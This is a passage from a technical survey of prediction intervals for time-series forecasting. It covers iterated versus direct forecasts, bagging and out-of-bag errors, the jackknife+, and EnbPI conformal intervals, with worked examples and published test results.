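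Results for Transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, are more one-sided. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Architecture*, found that forecasting the entire horizon in one pass was significantly better than iterating on long-horizon benchmarks. They attribute this to the accumulation of errors and to the mismatch between real inputs in training and predicted inputs in use. (They call the one-pass approach "direct", as do many authors on neural networks, but it uses one model for all horizons and not one for each.)

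### Pretrained models

Pretrained time series models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai, learn from a large collection of series from many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. They work in patches, which are short runs of consecutive values, so they can combine iterating with forecasting in one pass. To forecast 64 values in patches of 16, for example, a model can produce all four patches at once, one at a time, or a few at a time.

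Kim, Lee and Song (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models*, tested such splits on Chronos-2 and found no fixed schedule better than one pass. They also cite earlier evidence that TimesFM's long-horizon accuracy improved steadily on average as its output blocks got longer and the number of iterations fell.

Kim and colleagues then trained a small network to choose a schedule for each forecast, using a single pass when five copies of the network disagreed. This improved the point forecasts of Chronos-2 by 0.20% on average and by 0.68% on the 19 tasks with the longest horizons. Choosing schedules with knowledge of the outcomes would have improved them by 3.25% and 9.13%. Much of that larger gain may be luck, because the best of many forecasts, picked after the event, always looks good even if none of the schedules is really better. They do not claim to improve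 the models' intervals.

At long horizons, recent evidence for large neural networks favours forecasting in one pass or a few large blocks, while the evidence for short economic series favours iterating. These findings are probably compatible. A direct autoregression for month 24 has to estimate all its coefficients from one short, noisy record. A pretrained model learns from many series and uses most of the same parameters for every horizon, so it can avoid feeding its forecasts back in as inputs without adding as much variance.

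### What the choice means for intervals

The strategy also determines which residuals a bootstrap interval needs. For an iterated forecast, each simulated path draws a residual at every step. Victoria's Economic Bulletin, published by the Australian state's treasury department, notes that a direct forecast needs only one residual in total, because its residuals are already errors at the full horizon.

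This gives direct models some protection against a wrong form. For example, the residuals of a one-lag direct model for ten hours ahead already include the effect of a missing second lag. These residuals still tend to understate out-of-sample errors, and neighbouring ones cover overlapping periods.

The Bulletin's own method is for averages of iterated and direct forecasts. It draws one residual for a direct quarterly model, then takes the monthly models' residuals from the same quarter. If the series fell throughout that quarter, the simulated errors of all the models reflect the fall, as their real errors would.

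## From bagging to EnbPI: intervals from a bootstrap ensemble (1996 to 2021)

Bagging averages forecasts from many copies of one kind of model, each trained on its own bootstrap sample of the data, whereas the Bulletin's method averages forecasts from models of different kinds. Leo Breiman proposed bagging in the 1990s to make predictions more accurate, and soon afterwards used the observations missing from each sample to measure the average's error. EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), which Chen Xu and Yao Xie published in 2021, builds prediction intervals for time series from errors measured this way.

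### Averaging unstable models

Suppose three models forecast 30, 32 and 37 gigawatts for an hour in which demand turns out to be 31. Their squared errors are 1, 1 and 36, which average 12.7. The mean of the three forecasts is 33, and its squared error is 4. The difference, 8.7, equals the variance of the three forecasts. This equality holds for any set of forecasts, so averaging helps most when the models disagree.

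In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) tried bagging on regression trees, which sort the data with a series of yes-or-no questions and predict the average outcome in each final group. On five data sets, averaging 25 trees cut mean squared error by 21% to 46% compared with a single tree.

Trees gain this much because they are unstable. Changing a few observations can alter a tree's first question and everything below it. Nearest-neighbour methods are stable, so bagging barely changes their predictions. Bagging can make a stable method slightly worse, because a bootstrap sample represents the population less well than the full data set. In one of Breiman's simulations, with 30 possible inputs and 60 observations, bagging could help regressions that selected a few inputs but hurt those that used nearly all of them. An autoregression with a few lags and a long record is also stable, so bagging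 is unlikely to improve the grid operator's point forecasts much.

In 2016, Christoph Bergmeir, Rob Hyndman and José Benítez applied bagging to exponential smoothing to get better point forecasts rather than intervals. A smoothing model has to run through a series in order, so they couldn't resample single observations. They split each series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, resampled the remainder in blocks, and put the parts back together to make artificial series. They then fitted a smoothing model to each artificial series and combined the forecasts. On the monthly series of the M3 competition, the combined forecasts were more accurate than those from ordinary exponential smoothing.

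### Errors on the observations left out

A bootstrap sample contains on average about 63% of the distinct observations, as *A Machine Learning Alternative to P-values* (2017) explains, so about 37% of the models in an ensemble are trained without a given observation. The observation's out-of-bag residual is its actual outcome minus the average of those models' predictions for it. The same paper traces the idea to the statistical literature of the 1980s and 1990s, where it was called the "leave-one-out bootstrap".

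The bootstrap samples that miss an observation are random samples from all the other observations. Averaging the models trained on them therefore gives the prediction bagging would have produced without that observation. According to *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests* (2022), with very many models the out-of-bag error is almost equal to the error from leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the model without each observation in turn. Bagging gives the out-of-bag error without any refitting.

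It is rougher with few models. In an ensemble of 25, about nine models on average miss a given observation, and the number usually lies between 4 and 14. With ten models, about one observation in 100 appears in every sample, so no model can be tested on it. With 25, this happens to about one in 100,000.

Out-of-bag residuals also slightly overstate the error of the full ensemble, because an average of nine models is less accurate than an average of 25. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the models' forecasts around their common mean, the overstatement is about 3%.

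### The jackknife and the jackknife+

Statisticians used leave-one-out errors to build intervals before bagging. Apart from their signs, these errors are the predictive residuals that Politis and his colleagues resample. The jackknife interval is the full-data model's prediction plus or minus a quantile of the absolute leave-one-out errors.

*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) showed that this method has no guarantee and proposed a small change that gives it one. The changed method pairs each error with the prediction of the model that made that error. An example with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and a model that predicts the mean, shows the difference.

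| Number left out | Mean of the others | Absolute error | Mean minus error | Mean plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 1.00 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 2.75 | 6.25 | −3.50 | 9.00 |

For a nominal coverage of two thirds, the position in the sorted list is $\frac23\times(5+1)=4$. The fourth smallest error is 3.75, so the jackknife interval is $4\pm3.75$, or 0.25 to 7.75. The upper limit of the jackknife+ interval is the fourth smallest value in the last column, 8.5. By symmetry, its lower limit is the second smallest value in the second-to-last column, 1.0.

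The two intervals are usually almost identical, and both have close to the stated coverage if the model is stable. The jackknife can fail badly when removing one observation changes the predictions a lot, as in a least-squares regression with nearly as many coefficients as observations. Barber and colleagues construct an extreme case in which its coverage is zero because the algorithm always predicts worse from $n$ observations than from $n-1$, and the jackknife uses the errors of the $n-1$ models to build an interval around the prediction of the worse model.

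For exchangeable data, the jackknife+ interval covers the new value with probability at least $1-2\alpha$, whatever the model and the distribution. The factor of 2 comes from counting wins in a tournament that compares every pair among the $n$ observations and the new one. For each pair, a model fitted without either point predicts both, and the point with the larger error wins. The interval can miss the new value only if the new value wins at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of its comparisons.

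Few players can win that often, because they also have to play each other. With 20 players and $\alpha=0.1$, such a player must win at least 18 of its 19 games, so it loses at most one. Four players with that record would play six games among themselves, producing six losses, but they can have at most four losses in total. So at most three of the 20 players can have that record. Because the values are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the interval misses it with probability at most 15%. The same argument for any $n$ limits the probability of a miss to $2\alpha$.

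Removing the factor of 2 requires further assumptions, because Barber and colleagues constructed cases in which the coverage comes close to $1-2\alpha$ when $n$ is large. People who use the jackknife+ with a 90% target therefore expect about 90% coverage but have a guarantee of only 80%. Barber and colleagues also offer a more cautious version, the jackknife-minmax, which guarantees $1-\alpha$. It adds the error quantile to the largest leave-one-out prediction and subtracts it from the smallest, which gives −1.0 to 8.5 in the example above. In practice, the method is generally too conservative.

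### Reusing the models that bagging has already trained

The jackknife+ needs one fit per observation. If the model is itself an ensemble of 25, a record of 1,000 hours requires 25,000 fits.

Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, reduced this to 25. Their method trains the ensemble once. For each observation, it averages the models whose bootstrap samples missed that observation, and uses this average in place of the jackknife+'s refitted leave-one-out model. The method must still compute and average the models' predictions for every observation, but this usually takes little compute.

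The $1-2\alpha$ guarantee carries over to exchangeable data, provided the number of models is random. No model is trained on the new value, while about 63% are trained on any one training observation, which breaks the symmetry that the tournament argument relies on. Kim and colleagues restore it by imagining bootstrap samples drawn from all $n+1$ observations and then discarding those that contain the new one. About 25 of 68 such samples survive, but the exact number depends on chance, so the method draws the number of models from the matching binomial distribution. Kim and colleagues don't expect a fixed number to make a meaningful difference when there are many models.

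Kim and colleagues tested the method on crime, blog and medical data with only 40 training observations each. Its 90% intervals had coverage close to 90% and were about as wide, on the whole, as those from the version that refits the ensemble for every observation. With random forests as the underlying model, both methods gave narrower intervals than a single unbagged forest.

### EnbPI step by step

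Xu, one of the three authors of that paper, then worked with Xie to adapt the idea to data that are not exchangeable. The data for EnbPI are $T$ rows, each pairing an hour's demand with inputs such as recent demand or the temperature. In the version from Xu and Xie (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, the method works as follows:

1. Draw $B$ bootstrap samples of $T$ rows each, and fit one model to each sample.
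2. For each row, average the predictions of the models whose samples missed it, and subtract this average from the actual outcome. The result is a pool of $T$ out-of-bag residuals, with their signs.
3. For the hour to be forecast, compute $T$ leave-one-out forecasts, one for each row, by averaging the same subsets of models as in step 2. Average these to get the forecast.
4. For each $\beta$ between 0 and $\alpha$, take the $\beta$ quantile and the $1-\alpha+\beta$ quantile of the pool. Keep the pair that are closest together and add them to the forecast.
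5. When $s$ new outcomes have arrived, compute their errors, add these to the pool and drop the $s$ oldest. Don't refit the models.

The averaging rule can be a mean, a median or a trimmed mean. Xu and Xie found that 20 to 50 models are enough. The batch size $s$ is the number of intervals the forecaster issues before seeing any of their outcomes. With a small batch, the pool reflects changes sooner.

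Suppose the pool contains the ten residuals −3, −2, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9, the forecast is 50, and the target is 80%. The 10% quantile here means the smallest residual with at least 10% of the pool at or below it. Step 4 then compares these pairs:

| $\beta$ | Lower quantile | Upper quantile | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | 2 | 47 to 52 | 5 |
| 10% | −3 | 4 | 47 to 54 | 7 |
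| 20% | −2 | 9 | 48 to 59 | 11 |

EnbPI reports 47 to 52. The middle row is the central interval, which leaves 10% on each side. The shortest interval is narrower because the pool is skewed, and all its misses are on the high side. An operator who fears a shortage more than a surplus might prefer the central interval.

With only ten residuals, 47 to 52 is too narrow for an 80% interval. If errors are exchangeable and have no ties, a new one is equally likely to fall into any of the 11 gaps around the ten sorted values. Only seven of them lie between the smallest value and the eighth, so the coverage is about 64%. Split conformal prediction corrects for this by using $n+1$ in its formula, and EnbPI does not. With 1,000 residuals, a 90% interval loses only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points of coverage. Searching for the shortest interval lowers coverage a little further, since it favours stretches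 where the residuals happen to be crowded together.

To see how the pool slides, suppose the residuals in time order are 0, −2, 9, 1, −1, −3, 4, 0, −2 and 2, and $s=1$. Demand turns out to be 55, which is outside the interval and gives an error of 5. The 5 enters the pool and the oldest residual, 0, leaves. The pair giving the shortest interval is now −3 and 4, so the width grows from 5 to 7. The 9 will leave two outcomes later, when it becomes the oldest. If an outcome never arrives, for example because a meter failed, the method skips it.

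At first the pool contains only out-of-bag residuals. The entries added as it slides are out-of-sample forecast errors, since no model was trained on those outcomes, and after $T$ additions the pool contains nothing else. By then EnbPI closely resembles collecting errors from past origins, except that the model stays the same and the errors are one step ahead. Xu and Xie acknowledge that refitting can make the intervals narrower, but it may take a lot of computation for some models.

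### Three ways to centre the interval

The original algorithm, from *Conformal Prediction Interval for Dynamic Time-Series* (Xu and Xie, 2021), differs in two ways. It pools absolute residuals, so its intervals are symmetric. The 80% quantile of the ten absolute values above is 3, which would give $50\pm3$, or 47 to 53. It also centres the interval on the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the $T$ leave-one-out forecasts instead of their average. For a 90% interval, the centre is a value that 90% of the leave-one-out forecasts do not exceed.

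This pushes the interval upwards. Suppose the forecasts of 25 models for an hour have a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt. Averages of about nine of them have a standard deviation of roughly 0.27 gigawatts, so the 90% quantile of these averages is about 0.34 gigawatts above their center. If the forecast errors are normal and also have a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt, this shift alone reduces coverage from 90% to about 88%. With 1,000 models, the shift shrinks to about 0.05 gigawatts.

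The 2023 version removes the shift by averaging the leave-one-out predictions. Stocker and colleagues describe a third version that averages all $B$ models directly, since none of them was trained on the new hour. Its centre is nearly the same as that of the 2023 version, because every model appears in about 37% of the leave-one-out averages and so has nearly equal weight in their mean. When comparing published EnbPI results or choosing software, it helps to check which centre is used.

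### Resampling rows or blocks

Bergmeir and his colleagues needed blocks to keep neighbouring values together. Blocks matter less in EnbPI because each row includes its own past values as inputs, so a regression can learn how demand depends on the previous two hours whatever order the rows are in.

But drawing single rows does affect the out-of-bag residuals. A bootstrap sample that misses the row for 6 p.m. probably still contains 5 p.m. or 7 p.m. If the inputs include the previous hour's demand, the 7 p.m. row even contains the 6 p.m. outcome as an input. A flexible model can also learn the 6 p.m. error from its neighbours. Suppose neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9 and the model, whose inputs hardly change from hour to hour, copies the outcome of the neighbouring hour. Then the out-of-bag residual is the difference between two neighbouring errors, and its standard deviation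 is only 0.45 times that of a single error. Days later, when there are no neighbours in the training data, the forecast error is the difference between two almost unrelated errors, and its standard deviation is about 1.41 times that of a single error. An interval from the initial pool of residuals would be less than a third of the required width.

Resampling whole blocks reduces this leak. With 24-hour blocks, a sample that misses 6 p.m. also misses the rest of that block, so only hours near the ends of a block have close neighbours in the training data. Each block still has about a 37% chance of being missed, so step 2 works as before. Longer blocks reduce the leak further, but each sample then has fewer distinct blocks, and the fitted models vary more.

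Xu and Xie write that EnbPI uses a block bootstrap with $T$ non-overlapping blocks. Since the series has $T$ observations, each block contains only one, and the method is the same as drawing single rows, as the published algorithm does. A user who wants longer blocks has to change step 1 of the algorithm. The coverage theorem assumes that the leave-one-out forecasts are accurate, however they were obtained, so it doesn't depend directly on this choice.

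### The coverage bound

The theory starts from the model

$$Y_t=f(X_t)+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $X_t$ holds the inputs, $f$ is an unknown function and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The 2023 theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the most recent $T+1$ errors are independent and come from the same smooth distribution. The second is that the leave-one-out forecasts are within a small distance $\delta_T$ of $f$, both on average over the training rows (as a root mean square) and for the new row.

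The argument goes in stages. The new value lies inside the interval exactly when its residual ranks between the two chosen quantiles of the pool. If that rank is equally likely to be anywhere, coverage is $1-\alpha$. Two things disturb it. A finite pool of errors represents their true distribution only approximately, and the residuals differ from the errors because the model is not exactly $f$. Each disturbance gives one term of the bound:

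$$\left|P\big(Y_{T+1}\in \hat C\mid X_{T+1}=x\big)-(1-\alpha)\right|\le 12\sqrt{\frac{\log(16T)}{T}}+4(L+1)\big(\delta_T^{2/3}+\delta_T\big).$$

Here $\hat C$ is the interval and $L$ is the largest slope of the errors' cumulative distribution, about 0.4 for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If $\delta_T$ shrinks to zero as the record grows, so do both terms, and the coverage converges to the target.

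At realistic sample sizes, the bound is too loose to use. With perfect estimation, the second term is zero and the first is 1.18 at $T=1{,}000$, or 118 percentage points. A coverage probability can't differ from 90% by more than 90 points, so this bound is uninformative. With a year of hourly data, the bound is 44 points. Reducing it to five points takes about a million observations, or 114 years of hourly data.

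With perfect estimation and independent errors, the symmetric 90% interval from 1,000 residuals has a coverage of $900/1001$, or 89.9%, which is only about 0.1 percentage points below the target.

The second term requires even more accurate forecasts. If the operator estimates the autoregression coefficient as 0.95 instead of 0.9, the one-hour forecasts are off by about 0.11 (root mean square), and the second term alone comes to about 2. Yet the actual coverage one hour ahead is still 90%. To get the term down to six points, the forecasts would have to be within 0.001 of the truth. Xu and Xie describe their result as a worst-case analysis, and EnbPI performs much better in their tests than the result guarantees.

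The first term is larger when errors are dependent, as they are in many series. For errors that are a weighted sum of past shocks, the 2023 paper gives $12K\log T/\sqrt T$, where $K$ is a constant that depends on the process. For stationary, strongly mixing errors, it gives $12(M/2)^{1/3}(\log T)^{2/3}/T^{1/3}$, where $M$ bounds the sum of the mixing coefficients, which measure how much dependence remains at each distance in time. The table shows the first term in each case, with $K=1$ and $M=2$ for illustration. For a 90% interval, an entry above 0.9 gives no guarantee, because coverage can't fall more than 0.9 below the target.

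| Number of observations | Independent errors | Weighted sum of shocks | Strongly mixing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.18 | 2.62 | 4.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.42 | 1.11 | 2.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

With strongly mixing errors, even a billion observations would leave a gap of nine points. The bounds are weaker because dependent errors provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The 2021 paper, which treated strong mixing as its main case, gave a rate of $(\log T/T)^{1/3}$. The rate in the later version is larger by a factor of $(\log T)^{1/3}$, which is about 2.4 at a million observations.

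In the dependent case, the conditional form of the result also requires the error at time $t$ to be unrelated to the inputs at time $t$. This can fail when errors are autocorrelated and the inputs include past values of the series, because a high last value can be a sign that the next error will be positive. The interval's coverage can then differ between high and low starting points.

All of this applies to forecasts one step ahead. The argument extends to later times as long as the assumptions still hold, but feeding the model its own forecasts as inputs would add errors that $\delta_T$ doesn't include.

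Xu and Xie point out that the same theorem applies to split conformal prediction, with $T$ replaced by the size of the calibration set. EnbPI's advantage is that it uses every row for both training and calibration. With 1,000 rows, split conformal prediction might train on 500 and calibrate on the other 500, while EnbPI gets 1,000 residuals from models each trained on about 630 distinct rows.

### What "distribution-free" means here

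Xu and Xie call their intervals distribution-free because the method doesn't assume that the errors follow a normal or any other named distribution. They contrast it with DeepAR, a neural network forecaster that assumes a normal distribution for real-valued data. The errors can be skewed or have heavy tails, and step 4 will reproduce that shape from the residuals. The series doesn't have to be stationary. A random walk qualifies because its errors are independent, even though its level can drift without limit.

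In the conformal literature, the term usually promises more. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap covers at least $1-2\alpha$ for any distribution, any model and any sample size, provided that the data are exchangeable. EnbPI drops exchangeability and needs conditions on the errors and on the model in its place. (If the data are exchangeable after all, EnbPI can have the $1-2\alpha$ guarantee too, by drawing the number of models at random, never sliding the pool, and building the interval as the jackknife+-after-bootstrap does.)

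The condition on the errors rules out some ordinary cases. Suppose the errors are normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 1 at night and 3 during the day, and the model is perfect. The pool mixes both, so a symmetric 90% interval is about ±3.85 at all hours. It covers nearly every outcome at night and 80% during the day. Marginal coverage is still 90%, but the theorem's guarantee of 90% coverage at each input doesn't hold because the errors don't all come from the same distribution.

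The condition on the model is harder to check. Xu and Xie cite results under which $\delta_T$ shrinks to zero for certain neural networks when $f$ is smooth, and for the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, when only a few inputs matter. They have no such result for the bagged ensembles that EnbPI uses, and leave that to future work. The condition clearly fails in some cases, such as when regression trees forecast a series with a rising trend. A tree can't predict a value above the highest outcome in its training data, so its forecasts fall further behind as the series rises. Bagging doesn't help, because an average of trees has the same limit. The sliding pool would still widen the intervals as the errors grew, but the theorem would no longer apply.

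## How EnbPI performs, and what happens beyond one step (from 2021)

EnbPI's coverage bound is too loose to predict how well the method will work on a real series, so its performance has to be tested. Most published tests use one-step-ahead forecasts, and in these EnbPI's coverage is usually within a few percentage points of its target. Further ahead, its performance depends mostly on the model's inputs.

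### Solar radiation in Atlanta

Xu and Xie ran their main test on hourly solar radiation in Atlanta in 2018. They trained on the first part of the year, issued 90% intervals one hour ahead for the rest, and updated the pool after every outcome. Some models used only past radiation, and others used weather variables such as temperature and humidity.

The table compares EnbPI with two other methods. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap also uses out-of-bag errors but never updates them. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the miss rate used to build its intervals, lowering it after a miss and raising it after a hit. Each cell gives coverage, with average width in brackets.

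| Training data | Inputs | EnbPI | Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | Adaptive conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the year | Weather variables | 87.8% (213) | 75.4% (154) | 84.2% (210) |
| 10% of the year | Past radiation | 89.3% (205) | 74.7% (116) | 82.8% (179) |
| 28% of the year | Weather variables | 87.6% (208) | 81.5% (225) | 90.3% (257) |
| 28% of the year | Past radiation | 90.5% (227) | 81.9% (180) | 90.9% (212) |

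EnbPI's coverage stays within 2.4 points of the target in every row, even when the training data end in early February. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap falls about 15 points short with the smaller training set, but the comparison favors EnbPI, which updates with every new hour of data while the jackknife+-after-bootstrap keeps using its winter errors through the summer. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to the original EnbPI paper in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, arguing that a method without updates is in effect forecasting at a much longer horizon.

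Adaptive conformal inference also updates, so it is a fairer comparison. Its coverage is too low with 10% of the year's data but about right with 28%. With 28%, its intervals are also narrower than EnbPI's when past radiation is the only input. EnbPI therefore has an advantage in this test only on short records, probably because it needs no separate calibration data, while adaptive conformal inference set aside a quarter of its training data for that purpose.

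Xu and Xie report results for EnbPI and adaptive conformal inference using whichever regression model gave the shortest intervals, so the widths for both methods are a little optimistic. They repeated each test ten times, but the repeats differ only in their random resampling, so they don't show how the results would vary with another year's weather. Results for nine Californian cities and a Texas wind farm were similar. On a short series of greenhouse gas measurements, EnbPI's coverage tended to be too low, though it was better with a recurrent neural network than with other models.

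The model's inputs strongly affect its prediction intervals. In a later test on the last 2,000 hours of the Atlanta data, Xu and Xie added the hour of the day as an input. With 80% of those hours used for training, the average interval width fell from 100 to 50 and coverage rose from 86% to 90%, an improvement that no method of pooling residuals could have produced without that input.

### Tests by other groups

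Zaffran and colleagues simulated series of 300 observations, trained on the first 200, and ran every setting 500 times. The outcome was a nonlinear function of random inputs plus autocorrelated noise. They estimated the function with a random forest. As the autocorrelation grew stronger, EnbPI's intervals became shorter and lost coverage. With moving-average noise, whose correlation stops after one step, EnbPI had valid coverage and gave the shortest intervals of any method. Centring the intervals on the average forecast, as the 2023 version does, brought coverage closer to the target than the original centring did.

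A calculation suggests why the type of noise matters. The random inputs carry no information about the noise, so the forest can learn only its average level over the training period. If the noise is a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.99, it wanders slowly, and 200 observations cover only part of its range. Their standard deviation around their own average is about 0.66 times that of the noise, while that of the first forecast error afterwards is about 0.84 times, so the intervals start out too narrow. With moving-average noise, 200 observations cover almost the full range. The same calculation helps to reconcile this result with Xu and Xie's simulations, in which EnbPI kept its coverage with autocorrelated errors. Their coefficient was 0.6, and at that value the standard deviation of the observations around their average is only about 1% below that of the noise.

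Zaffran and colleagues found the opposite problem on real data, when they forecast French electricity prices for 2019. EnbPI covered more than 90% of outcomes, and its intervals were wider than those of adaptive conformal inference. The training years included price spikes of a kind that was rare in 2019. When the pool contains many large old errors, the intervals stay wide until those errors drop out.

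*Robust Gas Demand Forecasting With Conformal Prediction* (Mendil, Mossina and colleagues, 2022) tested EnbPI on seven years of weekly deliveries by Air Liquide, an industrial gas company. The data contained 29 series, each for one combination of production site, product and customer. A single set of boosted regression trees forecast the next week for all the series from the last four weeks, order data and holidays. EnbPI covered 87.8% of outcomes against a target of 90%. Split conformal prediction covered 87.9%, but its intervals were 12% wider.

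Coverage varied widely around the average. EnbPI covered about 75% of outcomes in the ten most variable series and about 98% in the ten steadiest, because it uses one pool of errors to set the same interval width for every customer. The customers whose demand is hard to predict, whom a dispatcher would care about most, therefore get too little coverage. When Mendil and colleagues scaled each error by a predicted spread, coverage in the groups moved closer to the target.

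The same thing happens over time within a single series. The tsbootstrap tutorial *EnbPI prediction intervals and the four calibrators* simulates a series whose volatility rises and falls. Fixed-width 90% intervals based on out-of-bag errors cover 90.0% of outcomes overall, but 94.3% in the calmest third of the series and 84.7% in the most volatile third. Taking the quantile from only the latest 60 errors narrows that gap slightly, to 91.3% and 86.7%, but lowers overall coverage to 88.5%.

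There is still little independent evidence on EnbPI, partly because benchmarks of interval methods usually hold the forecasting model fixed, and EnbPI needs its own ensemble. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) left EnbPI out of its comparison because the ensemble would have changed the model that all the other methods shared. A 2026 benchmark on sales data included EnbPI and found that its intervals contained the actual values less often than intended.

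### What the batch size changes

If a grid operator uses EnbPI to issue 24 hourly intervals at midnight and collects the outcomes the following midnight, the batch size is $s=24$. The batch size controls only when errors enter the pool, although Xu and Xie describe it as the number of steps to look ahead, which makes it sound like the horizon $H$. All 24 intervals use the same pool, so they have the same width from 1 a.m. to 11 p.m.

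Late updates alone do little harm if the pool of errors is large. If it holds 1,000, going from $s=1$ to $s=24$ leaves the last interval of the day without the 23 newest errors, which can move each limit by at most 23 places in the sorted list.

The size of the pool matters more when conditions change. If the errors are normal and their standard deviation suddenly doubles, coverage of a 90% interval drops to 59%. Even with $s=1$, coverage is only about 81% after 500 new outcomes (about three weeks of hourly data), because half of the pool still dates from before the change. When Xu and Xie simulated an abrupt change in the process, they cut the pool to the latest 100 errors and retrained the model on data from after the change.

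Without updates, EnbPI does badly when conditions drift. Xu and Xie trained it on Atlanta data from January to March, then issued every interval up to December without feedback. Coverage at individual hours was clearly worse than with updates.

They also warn that a larger $s$ makes intervals wider and coverage worse, because forecasts further ahead are harder. This is true only when the inputs get worse the further ahead the forecast is.

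### Five hours ahead, with the weather known

Xu and Xie's test of forecasts several steps ahead shows how much the inputs matter. They again trained on January to March in Atlanta, with one ensemble for the middle of the day and another for the morning and late afternoon. Each ensemble produced its five intervals for the day before any of those outcomes were available. To make the task harder, they deleted a quarter of the data at random.

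| Hour | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | 87% | 254 |
| 10 a.m. | 87% | 253 |
| 4 p.m. | 90% | 254 |
| 5 p.m. | 89% | 254 |
| 11 a.m. | 87% | 388 |
| 12 noon | 88% | 388 |
| 1 p.m. | 89% | 388 |
| 2 p.m. | 85% | 388 |

Coverage is between 85% and 90%, and the widths within each group are almost identical. These results are only weak evidence that one pool can serve several horizons, because Xu and Xie assumed that the temperature, humidity and wind speed at each hour were available when they made the forecast. A model that gets the 2 p.m. weather as an input can estimate the 2 p.m. radiation about as well at 9 a.m. as at 1 p.m., so its error should grow little with the horizon.

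In practice, the operator also has to forecast the weather. Suppose demand rises by half a gigawatt for each degree of cooling, the model's own errors have a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt, and errors in day-ahead temperature forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The two sources of error are then equally large, and their combined standard deviation is 1.41 gigawatts. A 90% interval calibrated on errors made with the true temperature would cover only 76% of outcomes. To avoid this, the operator can train and calibrate on archived temperature forecasts made the same distance ahead.

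Coverage in the Atlanta test was also much poorer around August than over the whole period. The ensembles were trained without summer data, and the pool of residuals had not yet adjusted.

Xu and Xie ran what looks like a harder test on wind power in Texas, with $s=24$ and only past values as inputs, and report valid coverage at the hours they show. They do not make clear which past values the model received for the later hours of each day. If it received the true values, the test measures how the method handles late updates, not how it performs when forecasting 24 hours ahead.

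### Matching the pool to the forecast

When the inputs are known in advance, as calendar variables and published prices are, the same pool works for every horizon. Suppose the operator's model uses only the hour and the day of the week, and its errors follow the autoregression with $\phi=0.9$ and shocks of standard deviation 1. The errors then have a standard deviation of 2.29 at every horizon, so a 90% interval of about ±3.8 is right for all 24 hours. It is wider than necessary for the early hours, though, because the operator knows the current error at midnight. An interval that used that error would need only about ±1.6 for 1 a.m.

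If the model uses recent values of the series, it has to replace them with its own forecasts after the first step. The out-of-bag residuals in the pool are one-hour errors, so they are too small for later hours. In the same autoregression, an interval built from them covers only 56% of outcomes ten hours ahead, and average coverage over the whole 24 hours would be about 58%.

What happens next depends on which errors enter the pool. The operator could record the errors of the forecasts as issued. After about six weeks, a pool of 1,000 would then contain equal numbers of errors from all 24 horizons, and average coverage would return to 90%. The single width would still be wrong at nearly every horizon, with coverage of 99.9% at one hour, 94% at five, 89% at ten and 87% at 24. Alternatively, the operator could rerun the model with the true past values and record those errors. These would again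 be one-hour errors, so the intervals would never widen and coverage would stay at 58%. This is an easy mistake to make, because the code that updates the pool usually has access to the true values.

The third approach is to train a separate ensemble of direct models for each horizon, so that the out-of-bag residuals reflect the growth in error beyond one hour. With 25 models per ensemble, 24 horizons require 600 models instead of 25. Training that many takes little compute for linear regressions but a lot for large neural networks.

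The French price test used a similar approach. An auction sets all 24 of the next day's hourly prices at once, and Zaffran and colleagues fitted a separate random forest for each hour, using prices from earlier days among the inputs. Each hour had its own errors, so EnbPI did not have to apply interval widths from a short horizon to a longer one.

Separate pools for each horizon are also slow to reflect changes. At midnight, the newest 24-hour error comes from the forecast issued the previous midnight, so the delay is as long as the horizon. Neighbouring errors also overlap, so a pool of 1,000 consecutive 24-hour errors covers only about 42 separate days.

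Other methods get errors at the right horizon with less computation. An ensemble of 25 models that each forecast the whole day at once gives out-of-bag errors for all 24 horizons. *A general framework for multi-step ahead adaptive conformal heteroscedastic time series forecasting* (Sousa, Tomé and Moreira, 2022) combines an ensemble with models that predict quantiles for all horizons at once, and reports coverage close to the target without splitting the data.

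An iterated model can also produce multi-step errors if the bootstrap leaves out long blocks. With week-long blocks, the models that missed a given week can forecast 24 hours ahead from origins inside it without having trained on any of the outcomes. Drawing single hours would not work, because the chance that a sample misses 24 particular hours is about 1 in 26 billion.

### Training on neighbouring and later hours

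Even one-step out-of-bag residuals can be too small, because the models that produce them were trained on neighbouring and later hours. Zaffran and colleagues point out that the original EnbPI used an ordinary bootstrap, which was not designed for time series. In their own version of split conformal prediction, they trained only on data earlier than the calibration data, because training on later observations may make the calibration errors too small.

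The usual fix is to resample blocks, which largely stops a model from copying the errors of neighbouring hours. But the model may still have trained on data from before and after the block it left out, and filling a gap is easier than forecasting.

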